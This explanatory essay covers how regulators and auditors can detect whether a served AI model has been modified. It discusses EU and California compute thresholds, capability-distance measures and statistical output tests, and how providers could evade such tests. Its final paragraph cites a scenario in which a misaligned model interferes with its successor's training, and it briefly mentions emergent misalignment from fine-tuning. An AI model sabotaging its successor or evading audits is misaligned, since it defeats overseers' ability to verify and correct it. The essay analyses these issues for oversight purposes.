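On this view, a provider should declare its model's training compute and capability rather than its exact weights. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, points out that AI systems change frequently as technology and commercial practice develop, so regulation has to cover their whole lifecycle. Few of these changes matter to a regulator, and some fix problems. A developer that finds its model giving dangerous advice will want to retrain it within days, and a compulsory audit every time the weights change would delay the fix.

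Supporters of this view would let providers change a model's weights, but providers would have to declare how much computation went into training the model and what it can do, and report again when either had changed a lot. Deciding how large a change makes a new model is hard. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, conclude that there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of threshold, so lawmakers have to pick one.

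### The European Union's one-third mark

The EU's AI Act measures training compute in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ of them matches the most advanced models, and its provider must then assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation for large dense models:

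C ≈ 6PD

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens takes about 3×10²⁵ operations. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but chose it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

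In the Commission's view, a company that modifies another company's model (a downstream modifier) becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is using more than a third of the original training compute. For the model above, a third is 10²⁵ operations, enough to train it on almost 17 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes about 6×10²⁰ operations, so a modifier could do that more than 16,000 times before reaching the threshold.

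The mark is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. With a fixed mark, the same modification could count for a large model and not for a small one. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original compute instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3×10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10²² for other general-purpose models. A modifier that didn't know the compute behind the example model would reach its mark after about a third as much compute.

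The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases. Those that do generally have to document only their own changes and new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the duties that apply to such models.

The one-third mark does not apply to the original provider. The Commission counts everything the provider does to a model after its large pre-training run starts, including further training after release, as part of one lifecycle. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises the result as "never a new model". Under this rule, DeepSeek's preview of V4-Flash and the retrained July 2026 release were the same model, even though the reported benchmark results improved greatly. The larger V4.1-Flash would probably count as a new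 model, since it presumably needed its own pre-training run.

Under the EU rules, a provider must keep its documentation current and maintain a running total of compute as its model develops. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also assess that risk continuously. If a provider trains a model with 8×10²⁴ operations and later adds 3×10²⁴ of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1×10²⁵ is above the systemic-risk threshold, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross it. The rules thus require a report when a model outgrows its declared class, but not each time the provider replaces one version with another.

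In May 2026 the Commission's website still had only the July 2025 text of the guidelines. They may be revised, since LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. The Commission's AI Office has also answered common questions about modified models. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a modifier's duties under these answers depend on how much they changed the model and who controls the resulting system.

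### California's "substantially modified version"

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer that used 9×10²⁵ operations for the original run and 2×10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would therefore have a frontier model, although neither stage alone reached the threshold.

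Unlike the EU's lifecycle rule, SB 53 can require the original developer to report on a new version of the same model. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report includes details such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in those assessments.

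The law does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial, while smaller ones don't have to publish a criterion. So each developer decides when its own report is due. The law requires large developers to comply with their frameworks and bans them from making materially false statements about their compliance, but a vague criterion would be hard to violate.

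From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year and consider whether people outside the company can verify them. The review does not have to cover what makes a modification substantial.

### When laboratories test again

The leading laboratories wrote such criteria into their safety policies before California required them. Several used "effective compute", which adjusts the amount of computation for improvements in training methods. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new evaluations at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling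 Policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

A model whose effective compute had grown fivefold would have met the compute criterion at OpenAI and Anthropic but not at Google DeepMind. The time limits covered gradual improvement, which is hard to express as an amount of compute. All three companies have since revised their policies. Under its April 2025 version, OpenAI relied more on judgement, for example about whether a significant change in how it deployed a model meant its earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied.

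### Declaring changes in advance

Some regulators let a manufacturer describe future changes when it first seeks approval. In the United States, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority in December 2022 to approve "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices. For devices that use AI, the FDA expects a plan to describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

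For example, the maker of software that detects tumours might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require each retrained version to find at least as many tumours as the approved version on a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms. The maker could then change the weights many times under one approval. The plan would not cover a version that failed the test or that the maker had trained to detect a different disease.

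The AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those companies use to recruit staff. If such a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider predetermined and documented at the first conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

Pacchiardi and colleagues considered extending this idea to general-purpose models that learn from their users. They know of no way to work out how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, which a provider would need to know, and they doubt that a method will appear soon. The maker of a tumour detector avoids this problem by testing each update on the one task that matters. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so an update could pass every planned test and still change the model's behaviour on a task nobody had tested.

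### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They propose comparing a modified model with the original by what each can do. A tester would give both models the same evaluations and score them in four broad areas of ability. The distance between the two sets of scores is

d = Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ is the original model's score in area i and bᵢ is the modified model's. If d exceeds a chosen threshold, the modified model counts as new.

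Suppose a provider updates its model every month, each update raises all four scores by 0.1, and the threshold is 1. Each version is only 0.4 away from the one before, so a regulator who compared successive versions would never find a new model. The third update is 1.2 away from the original, so a regulator who kept the original scores would find one after three months. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this measure, the sum of the changes, to the largest change in any one area, which would be only 0.3 after three updates. But the monthly distances add up only if each score keeps moving in the same direction.

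They also describe a measure that compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed rate of agreement, and c_exp is the rate expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 0.65. If they give the same answer 90% of the time, κ is about 0.71. The full version of κ uses the probability that each model gives to every option, but a simpler version needs only the chosen answers, so an outsider could calculate it for a closed model.

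The two measures can give different results. A modified model might answer every easy and moderate question as before but solve a new level of hard ones, so its ability scores could rise a lot while its overall agreement with the original stayed high. It might also make different mistakes while remaining equally capable. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour ability scores for general-purpose models because testing individual answers across everything such a model can do would require a huge number of benchmarks. The scores also show whether the model improved or got worse, which most of the statistical tests for changed answers do not. But a model can become more willing to cause harm without becoming more capable, and the researchers leave measures of such tendencies to future work.

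Their study sets no thresholds, which they consider a policy choice that needs data. It treats compute as only a proxy for a change in behaviour and calls for experiments to test how well such proxies work. The European Commission says the series of studies that includes this one informed its guidelines. The guidelines justify the one-third mark by the expectation that this much training will produce a significant change, but they cite no experiments showing that behaviour changes markedly at that point.

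### Checking a declared compute figure

An outsider cannot determine a model's training compute from its answers. Even an exact parameter count would not reveal it, because the amount of training data varies widely between models. The Commission's guidelines include a model with 600 million parameters that took about 1.3×10²³ operations to train and another with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5×10²². The smaller model used 70% more compute because its developer trained it on 11 times as many tokens.

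The regulator therefore starts from the provider's own estimate. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%. A provider that reported 8×10²⁴ operations could have used 1.04×10²⁵, above the systemic-risk threshold, and still be within this margin.

A model's declared training compute can leave out some computation that improves the model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". The student's total includes the compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the teacher. A student could therefore have a modest declared total even if its teacher took a very large amount of compute to train.

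Supporters can reply that training leaves records even if it leaves no trace in the answers. The guidelines allow providers to calculate compute from their hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's maximum speed and the average share of that speed in use. For example, 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a maximum speed of 9.89×10¹⁴ operations per second, would perform about 3×10²⁵ operations in 88 days at 40% of that speed. A regulator could compare these numbers with cluster logs, invoices and electricity bills. It would still have to find out which model the chips were training and whether the provider had also trained it elsewhere.

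The Commission can now demand such records. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). These powers give providers a reason to report honestly, but customers and independent researchers cannot use them.

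### Small changes that add up

A developer could try to avoid a compute threshold by splitting training into modifications that each fall below it. SB 53 prevents this for its threshold of 10²⁶ operations by adding up all the developer's training, and the EU does the same for a model's original provider. But these totals don't help with later updates to a model that has already crossed the threshold. Under SB 53, a developer whose frontier model exceeds 10²⁶ operations could release ten updates, judge each one insubstantial and never publish a second report.

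Modifications split among several companies can also stay below the EU's one-third mark. Suppose three companies in turn modify the model trained with 3×10²⁵ operations, and each adds 9×10²⁴. The total rises to 5.7×10²⁵, almost double the original, but no company reaches the mark. The guidelines set the mark for "the modification" and have no rule for adding up successive modifications by different companies.

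According to Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning*, the AI Office's consultation document would have covered part of this gap by also making a modifier responsible if its work took the combined compute past 10²⁵ operations for the first time. A company that added 2×10²⁴ operations to a model trained with 9×10²⁴ would have become a provider, although it had used less than a third of the original compute. Hacker and Holweg supported this rule to stop companies from avoiding duties by dividing development among themselves, but the final section on modifiers does not include it. Hacker and Holweg also propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, which could let a regulator see how much training a chain of companies had added.

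### Large effects from cheap fine-tuning

Compute is also a poor guide to what a modification teaches a model. Hacker and Holweg warn that even minimal fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model's behaviour changes significantly and unexpectedly. A company could also cause harm deliberately by fine-tuning a powerful model on hate speech. This would use a tiny fraction of the original training compute, far below the one-third threshold.

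The Commission can answer that the mark is only indicative. The actual criterion is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission promises to assess individual cases. It also admits that few modifications may reach the mark at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. But a company that relies on the mark will have little reason to test whether a small fine-tune has caused such a change, and the regulator may not know that the modified model exists.

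Hacker and Holweg considered treating every fine-tune as a substantial change until its developer had tested it thoroughly, but concluded that this would burden many small companies. They would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a "consequence scan", a structured review of what could go wrong. If the scan found major new risks, the company would become a provider however little compute it had used. Fine-tuning on carefully selected industrial data would normally pass the scan, while fine-tuning on a source known for hate speech would not.

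This combination would cover dangerous changes that the compute threshold misses, but the company making the change would carry out the scan. Hacker and Holweg would also hold that company liable for harm from defects if the modification was substantial, which would give it a financial reason to look carefully. But a scan can only cover consequences that someone thinks of, and emergent misalignment is dangerous partly because developers do not expect it.

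## Can ordinary variation in service be told from a changed model?

A regulator who suspects a company of quietly fine-tuning its model, and gets no help from the company, can examine only the model's answers. But an unchanged model's answers also vary from day to day and between providers. Supporters of output testing think statistics can separate this ordinary variation from the effects of a changed model. Cai and colleagues consider this method unreliable, so they turn to secure hardware.

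### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Some of the variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model server processes requests in batches and splits up its sums differently depending on the batch's size. The answer to one request can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

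*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies this as the main reason that hosted models vary even at temperature zero. It reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers. The request was "Tell me about Richard Feynman", and all 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the answers kept diverging from there. Rounding changes the choice of token only when two tokens are almost tied, but one changed token alters the context for everything that follows.

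The inference engine, the program that loads the weights and generates the text, can matter much more. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models on five engines and a reference program, using the same weights, prompts and type of GPU. They set the temperature to zero and sent one request at a time, so batching played no part. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference program and 61.9% on the Ollama engine. The two sets of answers differed on 27% of the questions.

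Two hidden defaults in Ollama caused most of this gap. The first was a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared and so interferes with step-by-step calculation. Turning it off raised the score by 11.7 points. The second was an extra start-of-text token added to every prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Other models were much less sensitive. Qwen3 4B's scores on the same problems stayed within 0.4 points on every engine.

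Pape and colleagues still found smaller differences after matching the prompts and settings. For example, when two tokens have the same score, the reference program always picks the one that comes first in the vocabulary, while an engine called LMDeploy picks whichever its parallel hardware happens to reach first. The border-input method relies on tied tokens, so a provider that switched between these two programs could alter the answers to many border inputs without changing the weights.

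Providers also set a default temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition and add their own system prompts, usually without documenting these choices. Six of the 36 endpoints that *API-TAIL* classified appeared not to apply the temperature the customer requested. An earlier study by the same researchers found that one developer's own endpoint applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared in the answer.

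### OpenAI's changing system fingerprints

OpenAI attaches a `system_fingerprint` field to some of its responses to identify the backend configuration that produced them. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, tells customers to use the field to monitor changes in the backend. If the field stayed constant whenever the configuration did, an auditor could use it to tell ordinary variation from a change in the system.

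Ristea and Mavroudis tested this between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent 11,600 requests to each of six model names, 69,600 in all. They kept the prompt, random seed, temperature, account and internet address the same, so any variation in the field had to come from OpenAI.

| Model name | Distinct values | Share of responses with the most common value |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
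| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

Customers treat the four dated names as fixed versions, but each returned dozens of different values. An auditor who took every new value to mean a new model would have had to repeat the audit constantly.

These readings show that OpenAI's serving configuration kept changing, but not that the weights did. The open-source server vLLM has a field of the same name. By default, its value combines the server's version, the way it divides the model among chips and a short hash of its settings, so installing an update or adding GPUs can change the value while the weights stay the same. OpenAI's field may work differently, since OpenAI has not published exactly what it covers. A provider that uses vLLM can also replace the value with any text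 it likes, so a constant value is weak evidence that the weights have not changed.

The field carries some information about the model. The names `gpt-4o` and `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` shared 121 values, which fits OpenAI's statement that the first name pointed to the second during this period. The May and November 2024 versions shared no values with any other name. But OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and omits it from its newer interface.

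Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that so much variation can defeat tests that treat a model's answers as direct evidence of its identity. Their readings do not establish this, because they cover only the field, not how much the answers differed between configurations. Chauvin and colleagues tracked the log probabilities of `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` from June to December 2025 and detected no change. Their monitor reported only large shifts, and the two studies cover different periods. Still, their result suggests that a provider can keep a model's answers fairly steady for months, which gives an auditor a usable baseline.

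### The evidence that output tests fail

Cai and colleagues tested whether a model's outputs could reveal changes that a provider was trying to hide. They first trained text classifiers to tell four open models from their 8-bit quantized versions, using 10,000 answers from each version. On new answers, the classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% accurate at telling larger models from smaller ones in the same series. The classifiers therefore probably failed because quantization aims to leave a model's answers almost unchanged, and replacement with a larger model may be easier to detect.

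They then applied the MMD test to endpoints where a quantized model answered only some of the requests. When it answered 20% of them, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, the power stayed below 20% even when the quantized version answered every request.

The formula for the MMD explains why partial substitution is so effective. If the declared model's answers have distribution P, the substitute's have distribution Q, and the substitute answers a fraction ρ of requests, then

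MMD(P, (1 − ρ)P + ρQ) = ρ² · MMD(P, Q)

In the earlier example with two possible answers, complete substitution gave an MMD of 0.32. At 20% substitution it would be 0.0128, which is 4% as large and much harder to distinguish from chance. This difficulty would benefit a developer that moves customers to an upgraded model gradually, but not one that wants every customer to have it.

Benchmarks did no better at distinguishing a quantized model from the original. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge and its quantized version scored 77.8%, while on graduate-level science questions the quantized version scored higher. A provider that had not published its temperature setting could also attribute a surprising score to that setting. Checking whether answers matched exactly failed even for honest services. At temperature zero, the answers of Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B on commercial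 endpoints never exactly matched those of the researchers' own copies across 100 prompts.

Log probabilities gave the strongest signal, but they differed slightly between two kinds of GPU and between software versions. Log-probability tracking gave useful results despite this variation, partly because comparing an endpoint with its own earlier readings cancels any lasting difference between the provider's machines and the auditor's. A later change of machines could still cause a false alarm. In the NeurIPS abstract, Cai and colleagues conclude that hardware and software variation defeats log-probability methods in production, but the other evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion.

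The argument that output tests are unreliable is strongest when the provider is dishonest. When the provider isn't trying to evade the test, the main difficulty is knowing how much variation to allow.

### Testing against many honest configurations

*API-TAIL* deals with this difficulty by comparing an endpoint with a list of honest configurations. Its null hypothesis is that the declared model produced the answers under at least one of these configurations. The list has 16 to 19 entries for each model and type of request, covering different temperatures, limits on unlikely tokens, repetition penalties, a default system prompt and lower-precision weights. The checker needs a copy of the declared weights but needs only text from the endpoint, typically one answer to each of 200 prompts.

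The first step measures how surprising each answer is to the declared model. The surprisal sₜ of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so unlikely tokens have high values. The checker also calculates the average surprisal Hₜ that the model's own choices would have at that position, and its variance σₜ². All three depend on the temperature T. The score of the whole answer is

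z(T) = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Suppose that at every position the model gives three tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The average surprisal is then 0.80 and the variance 0.49. In a typical 30-token answer from this model, the three tokens would appear 21, 6 and 3 times, and z would be 0. If another model wrote an answer in which they appeared 12, 9 and 9 times, z would be about 4.0. The declared model would very rarely write such an answer at this temperature.

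The second step removes differences that affect all the answers together. A provider that uses a higher temperature makes every answer somewhat more surprising, so the checker looks for the temperature between 0.30 and 1.80 that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero:

T̂ = arg min | Σᵣ zᵣ(T) |

Here r runs over the answers. This also accounts for much of the effect of penalties and default prompts. A substitute model that handles a tenth of the requests leaves a few answers that remain very surprising at any reasonable temperature, rather than shifting the whole set.

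The third step counts those answers. K is the number with a score above 3 at temperature T̂. To find out how many an honest provider might produce, the checker runs the declared model under every configuration in the list, simulates many audits and records the 95th percentile of K for each. The threshold is the highest of these percentiles:

τ = max over c in C of q₀.₉₅(K | c)

For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the test reported a substitution if more than 7 of the 200 answers scored above 3. At 10% substitution, about 20 of the answers come from the substitute, so the test works only if a good share of those 20 differ enough from what the declared model would produce to score above 3.

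The researchers tried the method on 26 commercial endpoints that they judged to be honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B. They tested both short answers at a fixed temperature and longer ones with the provider's default settings. The highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9%, and for 22 of the 26 it was at most 0.4% with both types of request. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents, not counting two to eight minutes of GPU time.

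To measure power, the researchers replaced 10% of the answers with answers from other models. Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. For Gemma-4-31B, it was at least 0.89 with every substitute, but the results for Qwen3.8-27B were more uneven:

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Power, short answers | Power, longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, served by another company | 0.33 | 0.69 |
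| Qwen3.6-27B, served by its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row is encouraging for an auditor looking for upgrades, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is many times larger than the declared model. But it also comes from a different developer, and the experiments did not include a much larger model from the declared model's own family.

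The zero is more worrying because Qwen3.6-27B is the previous release of the declared model and has the same nominal size, which makes this case the closest in the study to a developer switching between versions under one name. Doubling the number of requests did not help, and the power was only 0.07 even at 25% substitution. The same release was much easier to detect when another company served it, so the developer's serving settings probably made its answers look more typical of the newer model.

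### Why two older tests had no power

The researchers gave the MMD test and the rank-based test the same list of honest configurations and set their thresholds the same way. With 200 requests, neither could detect the main substitutes at 10%. Both respond to any difference between the endpoint and the reference, including the differences in temperature and penalties that the list is supposed to permit.

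Suppose the declared model gives one of two possible answers 80% of the time at temperature 1. An honest provider that uses temperature 0.7 would give that answer 88% of the time, and the MMD between provider and reference would be 0.012. Suppose a dishonest provider keeps the temperature at 1 but answers 10% of requests with a model that gives this answer only 30% of the time. The overall rate falls to 75%, and the MMD is 0.005. A threshold high enough to pass the honest provider would therefore also pass the dishonest one.

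API-TAIL's advantage comes from adjusting the temperature before it counts unusual answers. When the researchers skipped this step and scored everything at temperature 1, its power also fell to zero in three of the four combinations of model and answer length. The comparison is still somewhat unfavourable to the older tests, which the researchers had to adapt. The adapted MMD test used only two answers per prompt from each side, although a separate trial with ten also had zero power at up to 25% substitution. The largest share the researchers replaced was a quarter, so the older tests might still detect a complete replacement.

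### Deciding which configurations are honest

API-TAIL's low false-alarm rates depend on its list of configurations. Removing the five entries with penalties raised the false-alarm rate for short answers at the Qwen developer's own endpoint to 26.9%. An auditor who did not know about that provider's penalty would have wrongly accused it in more than a quarter of audits.

Adding entries reduces this risk but makes real changes easier to hide. One endpoint openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones, even though its weights may have been as declared. To permit all such prompts, an auditor would need a list that covered them, which might raise the threshold too high to detect a substitute. Someone also has to decide whether 4-bit quantization is an honest setting or an undeclared change. The researchers left endpoints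 with such weights out of their main false-alarm figures.

Tests with a single reference avoid these decisions because they support a narrower claim. Miao and colleagues, for example, count a false alarm only when the test rejects an endpoint that serves the declared model under the reference configuration. An auditor who relies on that false-alarm rate needs to know that the provider still uses that configuration.

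### False alarms over a year

A low error rate in one audit can still produce mostly false alarms if the auditor repeats the check often and real changes are rare. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a daily check would produce about 18 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from none at OpenAI, DeepSeek and Hyperbolic to 1.9 at Lambda and 2.2 at Fireworks. If m real changes happen in a year, the test detects each with power π, and the auditor runs N checks with false-alarm rate α, then

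share of alarms that are real ≈ mπ / (mπ + Nα)

Suppose a test is run 365 times a year, has a 5% false-alarm rate, and raises exactly one alarm for each real change. It would produce an average of 18.25 false alarms a year. If the model changes once that year, the share of alarms that are real is 1 / (1 + 18.25), or about 5%. If it changes twice, the share is about 10%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test would produce only one false alarm every two or three years, and about 73% of alarms would be real in a year with one change.

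An auditor can get close to this lower rate by repeating the test after an alarm. If each day's result were independent, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would give false alarms three days in a row about once every 22 years (a probability of 0.05³ for any given three days). A changed model would keep failing, so the auditor would lose little by waiting.

However, repeating a test removes only errors due to chance. If a provider installs new GPUs or changes a default penalty, its answers may differ from the reference every day, and three alarms in a row would be no better evidence of changed weights than one. Some of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected could have had such causes, because their strict threshold makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not rule out new hardware. The number of real weight changes may therefore be lower than their figures, although the same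 threshold would also have missed small ones.

### Whether light fine-tuning can be detected

The experiments described so far do not test whether a fine-tuned version of the declared model can be told from a wide range of honest variation, which is the comparison that matters most for a model retrained at the same size. API-TAIL allows for honest variation, but its substitutes were all separate released models, not fine-tuned versions of the declared one. Chauvin and colleagues' TinyChange benchmark includes very light fine-tuning, but it allows for much less honest variation. They mixed their test prompts with unrelated requests to reproduce the effect of batching, and ran the original and altered models with the same software. They detected a single training step, which shows that such a change can stand out from batching noise, but not that it would stand out from a new inference engine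 or an undocumented penalty.

Even under these easier conditions, low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) was hard to detect with any of the methods. In the smallest model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. A developer could still use light fine-tuning to change how a model behaves on a narrow subject.

There is also reason to doubt that API-TAIL would detect such a change. The method is designed to detect a few very unusual answers among many normal ones, but light fine-tuning would probably make every answer slightly different. The temperature adjustment might correct for those differences as if they came from an honest change of settings. To find out, researchers could fine-tune a model by known amounts, serve the original and altered versions under every configuration in the list, and report the smallest amount of fine-tuning the test can detect at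 a fixed false-alarm rate.

A provider could make small changes to the model easier to detect by reducing the ordinary variation in its service. If it declared its engine, penalties and system prompt, the auditor could test against one configuration and use a lower threshold. Thinking Machines rewrote the parts of its server that depended on batch size, after which all 1,000 answers to the Feynman request were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten software took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the standard version. New hardware or another software version could still change the answers, so the provider would have to announce those changes too. Replay checking removes more of the variation by fixing the random seed as well. All of these measures require the provider's help.

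## What does a passed check prove when weights can be copied and modified?

If an endpoint passes a check that allows for ordinary variation, the auditor knows that this endpoint behaved like the declared model for these queries at this time. If the evidence came from secure hardware or a cryptographic proof, the auditor knows that it ran the declared model. A certificate usually has to support a wider claim, that everyone who uses the model under its public name gets the declared version. A regulator worried about secret retraining would also want to know what the developer does with its other copies.

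Ristea and Mavroudis write r(i; c) for the configuration that an identifier i reaches in a context c, which can be as narrow as one type of account or one path through the provider's servers. An auditor observes r(i; c) in a limited number of contexts, but the certificate depends on all of them. Requests to i also never reach a copy that the developer runs under another name, so the auditor cannot detect that copy by sending more requests.

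### What each kind of check leaves open

When an endpoint passes an output test, the test has found no difference large enough to report. How much this should reassure the auditor depends on the test's power. Let q be the probability, before the test, that the provider has made a particular change. Let α be the test's false-alarm rate and π its power against that change. After a pass, the probability of the change is

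q(1 − π) / [q(1 − π) + (1 − q)(1 − α)]

The test by Gao and colleagues detected a swap from Llama-3.1 8B to the 70B model 75% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an auditor who had put the chance of such a swap at 10% should lower it to about 3% after a pass. If the test catches a light fine-tune only 10% of the time, a pass is almost no evidence against one, since it lowers the auditor's estimate only from 10% to 9.5%.

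Even a powerful test covers only the traffic it samples. Anthropic's routing faults of August 2025 gave some accounts much worse answers than others. Providers also try new versions on some users first, or serve different configurations in different regions. If 1% of accounts get a different model, an auditor with one account has a 1% chance of seeing it, however many requests that account sends. With n independent accounts, the chance is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 accounts and 95% for 300.

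Requests for the same model name can also go to different machines. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure both serve OpenAI's models, and Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a finding about one service cannot be applied to the other without separate evidence that the two are equivalent.

A check made today does not prove which model was running last month or will be running next week. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's chatbot Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem. Testing the later version could not have resolved this uncertainty.

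Size estimates have all these gaps, and a pass establishes less. It suggests only that the model that answered did not have far more parameters than declared. A fine-tuned copy has the same number of parameters as the declared model, and so do many unrelated models, so a pass is not evidence that the declared model answered.

With attestation by secure hardware, a customer whose software checks the attestation at every connection knows which weights are available to the server handling those requests, and no longer has to generalise from a sample. But each attestation covers one machine, so even a thousand cannot rule out another server running different weights. Cryptographic proofs have the same limit. Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation offers no protection if the provider controls the whole attestation infrastructure.

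### Tests that look like ordinary traffic

A provider that recognises test queries can answer them with the declared model and serve another model to everyone else. Defenders of output testing reply that tests don't have to be recognisable. The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues uses prompts from real conversations and sends each one once. *API-TAIL* typically needs one answer to each of 200 prompts.

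Disguising the auditor's requests as ordinary traffic works well against a provider that would have to pick them out of millions of similar ones. It works even better if ordinary customers run the tests from their own accounts, since they then measure the service they actually receive. However, the cheapest and most sensitive tests repeat very short, odd prompts, which are hard to disguise. The tests that can pass as ordinary traffic need a working copy of the declared weights, which only the developer can supply for a closed model.

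Ristea and Mavroudis distinguish between detecting changes that nobody is trying to hide, which a well-designed outside test will eventually do, and proving a model's identity when the provider has prepared for the test. They consider the second much harder, and impossible if the provider knows the test's questions. Ordinary-looking prompts make it harder for the provider to prepare, but they don't reveal anything about copies that never serve the public endpoint.

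### Copies that no endpoint check can reach

Copying a model doesn't change the original's hash, parameter count or answers, so a developer could train a copy for months on other machines while the public endpoint passed every check in this field. A copy may not need much storage either. The weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash would fit on one ordinary disk.

Developers have innocent reasons to keep such copies, and the next release usually begins as one. But the copies can matter more than the public version. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise when a company uses it internally, often long before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives the example of a misaligned model interfering with its successor's training. An auditor who tested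 only the released version would miss such interference.

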